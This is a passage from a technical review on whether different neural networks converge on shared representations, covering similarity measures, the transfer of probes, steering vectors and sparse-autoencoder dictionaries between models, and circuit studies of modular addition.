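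The fall in scores is expected, since the third setting heavily penalises even a 1% mismatch. The weaker trend is more informative because it suggests that larger models do not get much better at matching distances exactly. But the high scores at the tolerant setting are compatible with roughly similar distances, at least on the links the models share.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict because they test different things. Sharing neighbours or a spanning tree is a weaker form of similarity than sharing distances, and models can share neighbours without sharing a tree, or vice versa. A pair of models can therefore pass one study's test and fail another's.

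Shi and colleagues' strongest result concerns the minimum spanning tree, which includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour. Tree overlap therefore partly repeats mKNN with k = 1. Models P and R, for example, share three of the four links in their spanning trees, and all three join nearest neighbours. The link that differs joins the tree inputs to the animal inputs in P and to "tax" in R, which is the large-scale difference that CKA detects. In real pairs of image and language models, about 88% of the shared links were to a nearest neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size. This seriously weakens the tree-based case for global convergence.

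They largely confirm what Koepke and colleagues measured about gallery size. They enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 and computed mKNN with k = 10. Each doubling reduced the median overlap by about 33% for pairs of an image model and a language model, 14% for pairs of image models, and under 1% for Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. They attribute at least part of this drop to the finer scale of the comparison. But a finer scale lowers the score only if the models disagree at that scale, so this explanation doesn't remove the disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

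The sharpest dispute is about calibration. Shi and colleagues scored how consistently CKA rose with language-model size within four families, from −1 if it always fell to 1 if it always rose.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The cause appears to be the search over layers. The pair of layers with the most chance similarity sets the threshold τ, and it may not be the pair with the best raw score. If that chance similarity grows quickly with model size, the calibrated score can fall even when the raw score rises. For example, if the best raw score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.55, the calibrated score falls from 0.43 to 0.33.

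When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the CKA trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, but their evidence for a trend is fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends can also depend on whether extreme values are capped before similarities are computed, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN, even though every side in the dispute accepts the neighbour trend in some form.

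### Language models compared with each other

Most of this dispute is about comparing image models with text models, which receive different information. Two language models can receive exactly the same text, and their representations are much more similar.

Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families the same descriptions of ImageNet photographs. Within a category, such as pictures of one breed of dog, the models' RSA scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. On the Wikipedia images with detailed captions, language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Including the weaker components lowered the RSA score by only 0.003, whereas it undermined the agreement between images and text. Together with the stable overlap of the OpenLLaMA and Pythia pairs, these results are good evidence that language models share fine structure as well as broad categories.

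Two captions that share many words will probably get similar representations in any language model, whatever it has learned about their meaning, and this can raise the similarity scores between models. Calibration does not remove this effect, because shuffling the captions separates the shared wording along with the shared meaning. Untrained networks can also score highly on some of these measures. As in other comparisons, overlapping training text can raise the scores too.

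Koepke and colleagues also compute RSA with rank correlation, so two models can score 0.98 even if one stretches its large distances far more than the other. Agreement depends on the inputs as well. With the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, two language models from different families scored only 0.75.

### Shared attributes and word frequency

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, ask which inputs models agree on and why. They start from the idea that a representation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. In their model, the representation of an input X is

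f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, so the entry for "tree" is 1 for oak and 0 for cat. M lists the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. A contains the direction for each attribute, and η is the error left by limited training data. Z is the same for every model, while M, A and η can differ.

If the directions are nearly at right angles and the error is small, the inner product of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. Accurate models will then place inputs with many shared attributes close together. But the strength of each attribute can differ between models, which changes the distances. This would explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances.

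Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by using SAEs to extract candidate attributes from each model's representations. Two models' SAE features were typically more alike than the representations they came from. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling every vector to length one also made the models' representations more alike, which suggests that part of the mismatch is a simple difference in position and length.

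Their most relevant finding for the word-statistics explanation comes from comparing large language models with text-embedding models on common English words. mKNN with k = 10 was higher for more frequent words, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the frequency, so a word that appears four times as often would have about half the shortfall. Sampling error in word counts shrinks at the same rate, so we would expect this pattern if models estimate their geometry from text. But the result is only a correlation, and frequent words differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a tokeniser is more likely to give a frequent word a single token.

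The paper also offers a different explanation for the effect of width. A wider model has room for attribute directions that are closer to right angles with each other, so the attributes interfere less and the shared structure is clearer. Across 30 models, the SAE directions were closer to right angles in the wider ones, but the raw representations were not. Some of the extra similarity between wide models may therefore be real.

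This account explains which inputs models represent similarly better than it explains the shapes of those representations. A month's place in the year is a matter of degree rather than a set of binary values, and the vectors an SAE uses to cover a circle overlap with their neighbours instead of being orthogonal.

### Testing the shape of a concept

A whole-model score may barely depend on whether both models arrange the months in a circle. If the twelve months are among 1,024 inputs, pairs of months make up 66 of the 523,776 pairs, or about one in 8,000. Rearranging the months at random in one model would barely change its RSA score with another. CKA would barely change either, unless the months were unusually far from the average, like "tax" in models P and Q.

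mKNN has a different problem. In a broad sample of words, the ten nearest neighbours of a month are probably all other months. There are only eleven others, so any two lists of ten must share at least nine. Two models would score at least 0.9 on the months even if one of them had the calendar in random order. At k = 2 the score would be informative, because a month's two nearest neighbours on a circle are the months before and after it, and a random order would match only 18% of them on average. A researcher would need to know the size of the concept to choose a suitable k.

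A low score also doesn't show that two models lack a shared structure. An image model and a language model with an overlap of 0.16 could both arrange the months in a perfect circle, just as the two trees stay together in models P and R while the overall arrangement changes.

Whole-model scores are relevant to the broader claim that text statistics fix the geometry of the whole vocabulary. That claim implies that language models trained on similar text should agree closely on any sample of words, but the evidence suggests that agreement is uneven. Štefánik and colleagues found lower RSA scores for random tokens than for numbers, and Bangachev and colleagues found less overlap for rarer words. Months are common words with a regular pattern of use, so they are probably among the words on which models agree most.

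A direct test of the months would compare the two models' Gram matrices for those twelve words alone, then check the score against scores from shuffling the month labels in one model. A high score would still mainly confirm the calendar order, as in the worked example where one model lacked half of the other's dimensions. Researchers would also need to compare the sizes of the one-cycle and two-cycle circles in each model to find out whether the models share the same distances between months.

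## Carrying probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries between models

A similarity score measures how alike two models' representations are, but it doesn't show whether a finding about one model holds for the other. A more practical test is to take a tool built for one model and try it in another. The tool could be a linear probe that detects whether a statement is true, a steering vector (a vector added to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour) or an SAE's feature dictionary. Each takes labelled examples or a lot of computing to produce, and researchers usually start again with every new model. If models share a geometry, a single map between two models could transfer all three tools.

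### Fitting a map and moving a vector

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run models A and B on the same neutral text, which has nothing to do with the concept of interest, and record both models' hidden states at matching points.
2. Fit a map that predicts B's hidden states from A's. It can be affine, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector, or restricted to a rotation or reflection.
3. Use the map to carry the vector from A to B.
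4. Test the vector in B. Compare it with a vector made in B itself, with a random direction, and with a vector carried by a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

The fit uses no labels for the concept, so the carried vector can work in B only if both models represent the concept along directions that the map connects.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why probes and steering vectors need different rules. Write the map from A to B as *Mh + m*, where *h* is a hidden state of A. A steering vector δ is a displacement. It moves A's hidden state from *h* to *h + δ*, which moves the mapped state from *Mh + m* to *M(h + δ) + m*. The constant cancels, so the steering vector in B is

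Mδ

A probe is a set of weights *w* that turns a hidden state into a score, *w·h*. To use it in B, we first have to predict A's hidden state from B's, with a reverse map *Nh′ + n*. The score is then

w·(Nh′ + n) = (Nᵀw)·h′ + a constant

The probe in B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns exchanged). Researchers often fit M and N separately, and the two don't exactly undo each other, partly because the models' hidden states may have different numbers of coordinates.

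Models A and C from the start of this report show the difference. January is (1, 0) in A and (3, 0) in C, while April is (0, 1) in both, so M multiplies the first coordinate by three and N divides it by three. The step from April to January in A is (1, −1). The steering rule converts this step to (3, −1), and adding that to April in C gives (3, 0), which is January. The probe rule would convert it to (1/3, −1), which moves April only to (1/3, 0).

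A probe with weights (1, 2) gives January a score of 1 and April a score of 2 in A. The probe rule changes the weights to (1/3, 2) and keeps both scores. The steering rule would change them to (3, 2), which would give January a score of 9 and April a score of 2, reversing their order.

The two rules give the same vector if the models' representations differ only by a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. They give different vectors when one model's representation is a stretched version of the other's, or when the fitted maps are inaccurate.

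### Matching the months without labels

Step 1 pairs up the two models' hidden states by giving both models the same text. Without these pairs, shape alone may not determine the map. Suppose two models each place the months at twelve evenly spaced, unlabelled points on a circle. Twelve rotations and twelve reflections each lay one set of points exactly on the other, but only one of these 24 maps sends every month to itself. Comparing Gram matrices can't identify it, because all 24 maps preserve every distance.

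Labelling January in both models leaves two possible maps between them, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps February with December, March with November, and so on. With the mirror image, a steering vector from January to February would push the second model towards December. Labelling a second month identifies the correct map unless that month is July, which is opposite January and so stays in place in the mirror image too.

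Other words can replace labelled months. If a researcher has matched "ski" and "Easter" across the models, "ski" shows which side of the circle is winter and "Easter" shows which direction leads to spring. Irregularities such as the displaced "May" also help if both models have them. A whole vocabulary is probably much less symmetric than the months, so matching without labels is possible in principle. Jha and co-authors reported doing this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which translates text embeddings from one model to another without paired examples.

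Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained SAEs to align different models. They distinguished between matching two whole clouds of vectors and matching the individual vectors inside them. On real embeddings, training without paired data failed to match individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data fixed this.

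The circle of months shows how such a failure can happen, because all 24 maps match the two clouds perfectly. A common extra requirement is that a vector mapped to the other model and back should return to where it started. This doesn't help, because a map that moves every month forward by one and a return map that moves it back by one also meet the requirement. The two studies used different methods, so the failure of one does not refute the other. But a few known pairs are clearly valuable, and the transfer studies below all use pairs.

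### Transfer within a model family

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without running them on any text. They used the output tables, which hold the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. They first compared the vectors for 20,000 tokens in models from the same family. The cosine similarities between pairs of tokens usually correlated strongly across models, but less strongly in the Gemma 2 family. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables, only the output tables matched well.

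They then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's output vectors to the other's, and applied the map to steering vectors from hidden layers. A map fitted at the output can work on these vectors because residual connections carry part of the steering effect from an earlier layer to the output unchanged.

The team carried steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for short-term rewards. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The carried vectors usually changed the probability of that answer much as the 8B model's own vectors did. In GPT-2 models, carried vectors also usually reduced toxic text about as well as the models' own vectors.

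Lee and colleagues did not compare these results with a random direction or a map fitted on shuffled tokens. Such controls matter because steering in any direction can change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the steering vectors raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, while random directions with the same side effects raised it by 1 to 9 points.

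Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between hidden states of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They trained the maps for both directions together, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. They tested each map by using it to stitch the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

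| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Every other combination did worse than either of its models alone. The maps therefore preserve a lot of information but lose some, even between models trained on the same data.

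On average across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller of the two Pythia models were about as accurate on the larger model's mapped hidden states as probes trained directly on the larger model.

Steering was less consistent. For each of several European languages, Chen and colleagues made a vector that causes Gemma 2 to reply in that language, then carried it between the 2B and 9B models. They tested it on 163 prompts that did not specify a language. The carried vectors worked on average, but depending on the language, they either worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector or had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. This may be because models estimate these directions from text and see less of it in rare languages, but the evidence is only a correlation. Vectors for instructions about reply format transferred less well.

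### Moving a feature dictionary

Moving an SAE requires both rules because each feature has two directions. The encoder direction detects the feature in a hidden state, so it is multiplied by Nᵀ, like a probe. The decoder direction adds the feature back when the SAE rebuilds the hidden state, so it is multiplied by M, like a steering vector. The SAE's constant terms also change to account for *m* and *n*.

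Chen and colleagues found that SAEs moved this way from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's hidden states unexplained. This is partly because a moved SAE can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Moved SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from the moved SAE reduced the compute needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, counting the compute used to fit the maps.

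The team also asked which features transfer. They used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

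### Transfer between model families

Models in the same family usually share their training text and tokeniser, so transfer between families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They carried probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in both directions between every pair of models, for 12 comparisons in total.

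They used different vectors for the two tasks, because the best probe is often a poor steering vector. The standard steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it. A good probe also gives less weight to directions in which examples vary a lot within each group. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. To make such comparisons fair, they scaled each steering vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

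A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own probes' margin above guessing. Carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The receiving models' own probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98, which is close to the maximum. In that range, a probe can lose a third of its separation between the two groups and still keep about 85% of its score above guessing. When separation was measured directly, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it and did better than steering in nine comparisons. The maps also predicted hidden states less accurately on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than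 on neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they involve only three models, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance.

Using the correct rule had a much clearer effect. The table gives the truthfulness results as a share of the receiving model's own performance, where 0 means guessing or no effect.

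| From and to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

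Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule were almost useless, as were steering vectors carried out of Gemma by the probe rule. If Gemma differed from the other models only by a rotation, and the maps were accurate, the two rules would have given the same result. However, a map restricted to a rotation carried probes about as well as the affine maps did in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were the comparisons that carried sentiment probes into Gemma. The researchers did not test steering with the rotation.

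### Rotating words between language and vision models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations more thoroughly, with a steering vector for every word. A word's steering vector points in the direction in which a small push to the hidden state most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To find these vectors, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state affects the last layer and averaged the result over many texts, which gives a matrix J, called a Jacobian. A word with output vector *u* has the steering vector Jᵀu. This is the probe rule applied between two layers of one model, because *u* is used to compute the word's score from the last layer.

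Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and have less effect on "carburetor". To a first approximation, the size of each side effect is proportional to the inner product of the two words' vectors. These inner products are the entries of the Gram matrix, so comparing side effects between models also tests whether they share the same geometry.

For 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, the team fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. For each test word, they steered the receiving model once with the vector carried over from the other model and once with its own vector, then correlated the two vectors' side effects on 2,499 other words.

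| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after evening out each model's variation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The second row allows for differences in how strongly each model varies along its own axes, which removes almost all of the gap between a rotation and the best linear map. Two models with the same monthly waves but different ratios between the radii of their circles differ in this way. These differences change distances, so the language models match only approximately up to a rotation. When two models each used their own vector for the same word, the side effects in the two models had a correlation of only about 0.44 to 0.51.

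Murphy and Brostow then carried word vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" and added it to the part of the hidden state that represented one half of a picture of two dogs. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half only. Across many pairs of objects, this worked in 92% of tests, compared with 100% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors and 0% for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. But Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could have created the match.

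Image classifiers that have never seen text are a better test. The team used 19 classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories, and attached the category names only afterwards to fit the rotations. They then tested 120 categories left out of the fit. The carried vectors multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20 relative to the others, while a rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. Transfer in the other direction, from classifiers to language models, worked about as well.

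In both directions, the rotation achieved about 85% of the effect of the best linear map. Forbidding stretches therefore reduces the effect only a little, but this ratio doesn't measure how much the models have in common. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the rotation had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and even the best linear map had only 23% to 27%. For vectors carried into the classifiers, two-thirds of the effect also applied to closely related categories. The intended category gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The vectors therefore transfer mostly a broad category, a pattern Koepke and colleagues also found when they compared nearest neighbours across images and text.

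The study also helps explain why a rotation could be the right kind of map for transformers. The next layer can undo a stretch only if it receives the stretched vector unchanged, but most transformers first rescale each vector to a standard length. A stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so no fixed set of weights can undo it once the rescaling has removed those lengths. Murphy and Brostow prove that only rotations and uniform scaling avoid this problem, apart from a harmless shift in one common form of rescaling. Their result fixes the angles within each model but gives no reason to expect two models to have the same angles.

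### One dictionary for several models

Early attempts to compare feature dictionaries matched them after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan et al., 2024) paired features with correlated activations from separately trained SAEs, and found significant similarities between the models' feature spaces. However, this kind of matching requires the models to share a tokeniser, and finds partners for only a minority of features.

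Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. Training works as follows:

1. A program divides the text into spans that end at the same place under all four tokenisers, and records each model's hidden state at the end of each span.
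2. Each model's encoder scores every feature. The method rescales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up and keeps only the highest-scoring features.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's hidden state from those features. It also has to rebuild that hidden state from the other models' scores.

In about half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features by itself, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

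When used with one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in hidden states, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Rebuilding one model's hidden state from another's feature scores explained 74.9%. This did better than an affine map between the hidden states for every pair of models. The activations of a shared feature were also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features matched after training.

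Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that work for all four models. Selecting features jointly also forces the same ones to be active in every model, which raises the correlations. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection, but lower ones when features were selected separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested, and treat the PRH as a possible explanation rather than an assumption. Their results do not show that SAEs trained separately on the four models would have learned the same features.

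Dhimoila and colleagues make a related distinction between translating representations and matching features. Suppose one model's SAE covers the circle of months with twelve directions, one for each month, and another model's SAE covers it with four, one for each season. A map could translate perfectly between the two models even though most features in the first SAE have no match in the second. In their experiments, training for either good translation or matching features did not reliably produce the other.

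### Why a successful transfer leaves the cause open

Vectors can transfer between models without loss even when the models' geometries differ. Models A and C have an RSA score of only 0.32, yet the two rules carry every probe and steering vector between them perfectly. Successful transfer with an affine map is therefore evidence only that the representations match up to a linear transformation. It is stronger evidence of shared distances if the map is a rotation and the carried vector works nearly as well as the receiving model's own.

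A steering vector carried from another model can work even when it points in a different direction from the receiving model's own. Sadeghi and Becker found this when they carried sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The cosine similarity with Gemma's own vector was −0.17 for Llama's vector and −0.02 for Qwen's, no better than for vectors made from shuffled labels. Both still had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector. Much of Gemma's own vector is apparently unrelated to sentiment.

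It is also unclear how much belonging to the same model family helps transfer. The within-family studies used different vectors and measures from the cross-family ones, and none of them moved the same vector by the same method in both settings. Family is not the only factor, since some language vectors failed to transfer between two sizes of Gemma 2, while word vectors rotated between families made the intended word the model's top prediction in over 90% of tests.

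None of the studies isolates the statistics of the training text as the cause. Murphy and Brostow come closest, with two checks. In one, they compared the language models' word vectors after removing whatever they could predict from PMI and from GloVe embeddings, which are also based on co-occurrence counts. The CKA between models from different families fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. They conclude that corpus statistics do not explain the agreement.

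That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The PMI values came from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, a tiny sample compared with the models' training data, and the method could remove only linear effects. The check also leaves out longer patterns of words, which are statistics of the text too. The check does suggest that simple co-occurrence is not the whole explanation, which fits the low scores of word embeddings on last digits.

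The second check, by contrast, showed that word counts alone are enough to produce directions that can steer a modern model after a rotation, though less reliably than a language model's vectors. When the team rotated GloVe vectors, which are built from word counts, into Qwen3-VL, the model named the new object in 51% of tests. Language-model vectors reduced to the same 300 dimensions succeeded in 74%, and full ones in 87%.

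The same study also compared eight video classifiers with different architectures, seven transformers and one purely convolutional network, all trained to recognise the same 400 human actions. Rotations fitted on 318 actions transferred 80 others between the models with 98% of the effect of the best linear map. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared architecture, but the models shared a training task, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with different data.

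Zhou and colleagues did vary the text when they rotated a country's hidden state from an English model into a German one, but English and German texts describe much the same world. A more direct test would be to fit maps between models that share an architecture but differ in whether their training text was deliberately altered, such as Fu and colleagues' models trained on original and swapped numbers. If text statistics determine the geometry, vectors for the altered words should transfer badly, while vectors for other words should transfer well.

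## The same shape with different computation

A probe or steering vector that works in a second model shows where that model represents a concept, but not what the model does with it. A circuit explanation describes how particular neurons and attention heads combine representations to produce an answer, such as how a model gets from "six months after August" to "February". Two models that both place the months on a circle may not calculate with it in the same way, as experiments on small networks and on Llama 3.1 suggest.

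### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. Both learned embeddings that place the numbers on circles:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

Here w = 2πk/59, and k is how many times the numbers go around the circle. According to Zhong and colleagues, the two networks combine these embeddings differently.

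The network with ordinary attention uses the "clock" algorithm, which adds the two angles. It relies on the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

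The network with fixed attention uses the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two embeddings. The result is a point inside the circle:

½[E(a) + E(b)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The point's direction gives half the angle of the sum. The network doubles the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it never has to multiply one input by the other. The score for c is approximately

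|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

A 12-hour clock face shows the difference. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between 10 and 3, which lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15 degrees also gives 1 o'clock. But for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish these sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of k.

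The outputs of the two networks fit this account. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, that network answered 91.4% of sums correctly, while the ordinary-attention network answered all of them correctly. Making attention gradually more flexible produced a sharp switch from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch.

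Among the networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They found that the total input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

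If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the layer receives only the sum of the two embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm. In hundreds of trained networks, with or without ordinary attention, the two phases nearly always matched closely. Even the clock network released by Zhong and colleagues showed the pizza algorithm's disc of midpoints. The study concludes that the clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* likewise describes the clock and pizza networks as carrying out the same approximate method, despite low-level differences.

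The disagreement is partly about how much detail an explanation should include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first layer keeps both positions, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They count the disc and the torus as one family because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. But that map discards information, and only a network with the disc has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. An explanation of one network's errors could therefore fail for another with the same circular embeddings.

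### Llama adds months as numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a full-sized language model, does modular addition. It finds that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could instead rotate August halfway round.

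Swapping parts of the last token's hidden state between prompts showed that the addition happens at layer 18. Just before that layer's feedforward block, swapping the part that carries the starting month changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases. Just after the block, the success rate of this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the part that carries the answer began to work. The same layer did the addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

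The team then moved the answer's part of the hidden state between tasks. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they moved it from the August question into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such transfers from months to sums, the predicted number appeared in over 60% of cases, and a month never did. A calculation on a twelve-month circle would not distinguish totals of 3 and 15, because both give March, but month questions with those totals produced different numbers in this test.

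Probes could not reliably detect the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they detected circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are the periods in number embeddings. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feedforward block, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the block's other neurons reduced it to 86%.

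Llama's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only about 68% when the total was between 12 and 24, even though on a circle going from December to February is the same 60-degree turn as going from June to August. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, moving the hidden state into an ordinary sum often still revealed the correct total, which suggests that many of its errors come from converting the total to a month.

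The circle of months therefore describes how Llama represents the starting month, and later the answer, but not how it gets from one to the other. Engels and colleagues' interventions on the circle are compatible with this, because moving the starting month around its circle should change the answer whether the model then rotates or adds.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards. They did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February. They also had to enlarge the number circles tenfold to steer the answer, so the circles may not be the only thing that determines it.

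### Agreement on reasoning problems

In a broader study, *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt and measured the similarity between models using CKA. The table gives averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

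| What they compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed a similar gap (0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones), and nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems. The effect was clear for science and misconceptions, almost absent for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed are more likely to reason alike. They acknowledge that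 they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

Usama and Chang also suggest that models are more alike when they fail because attention spreads more evenly over the prompt on hard problems, which makes each model's hidden state more like an average of the input. In six models, the spread of attention correlated with difficulty with a magnitude of about 0.43, which is less than a fifth of the variation. They consider the greater agreement on failed problems contrary to the PRH, and the mathematics result consistent with it. However, the PRH predicts that more capable models will be more alike, and makes no direct prediction about easy and hard problems.

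The "decision" is the first layer where a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA drops from 0.875 to 0.274 after this layer, which would suggest that models encode a problem similarly but work out the answer differently. But the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

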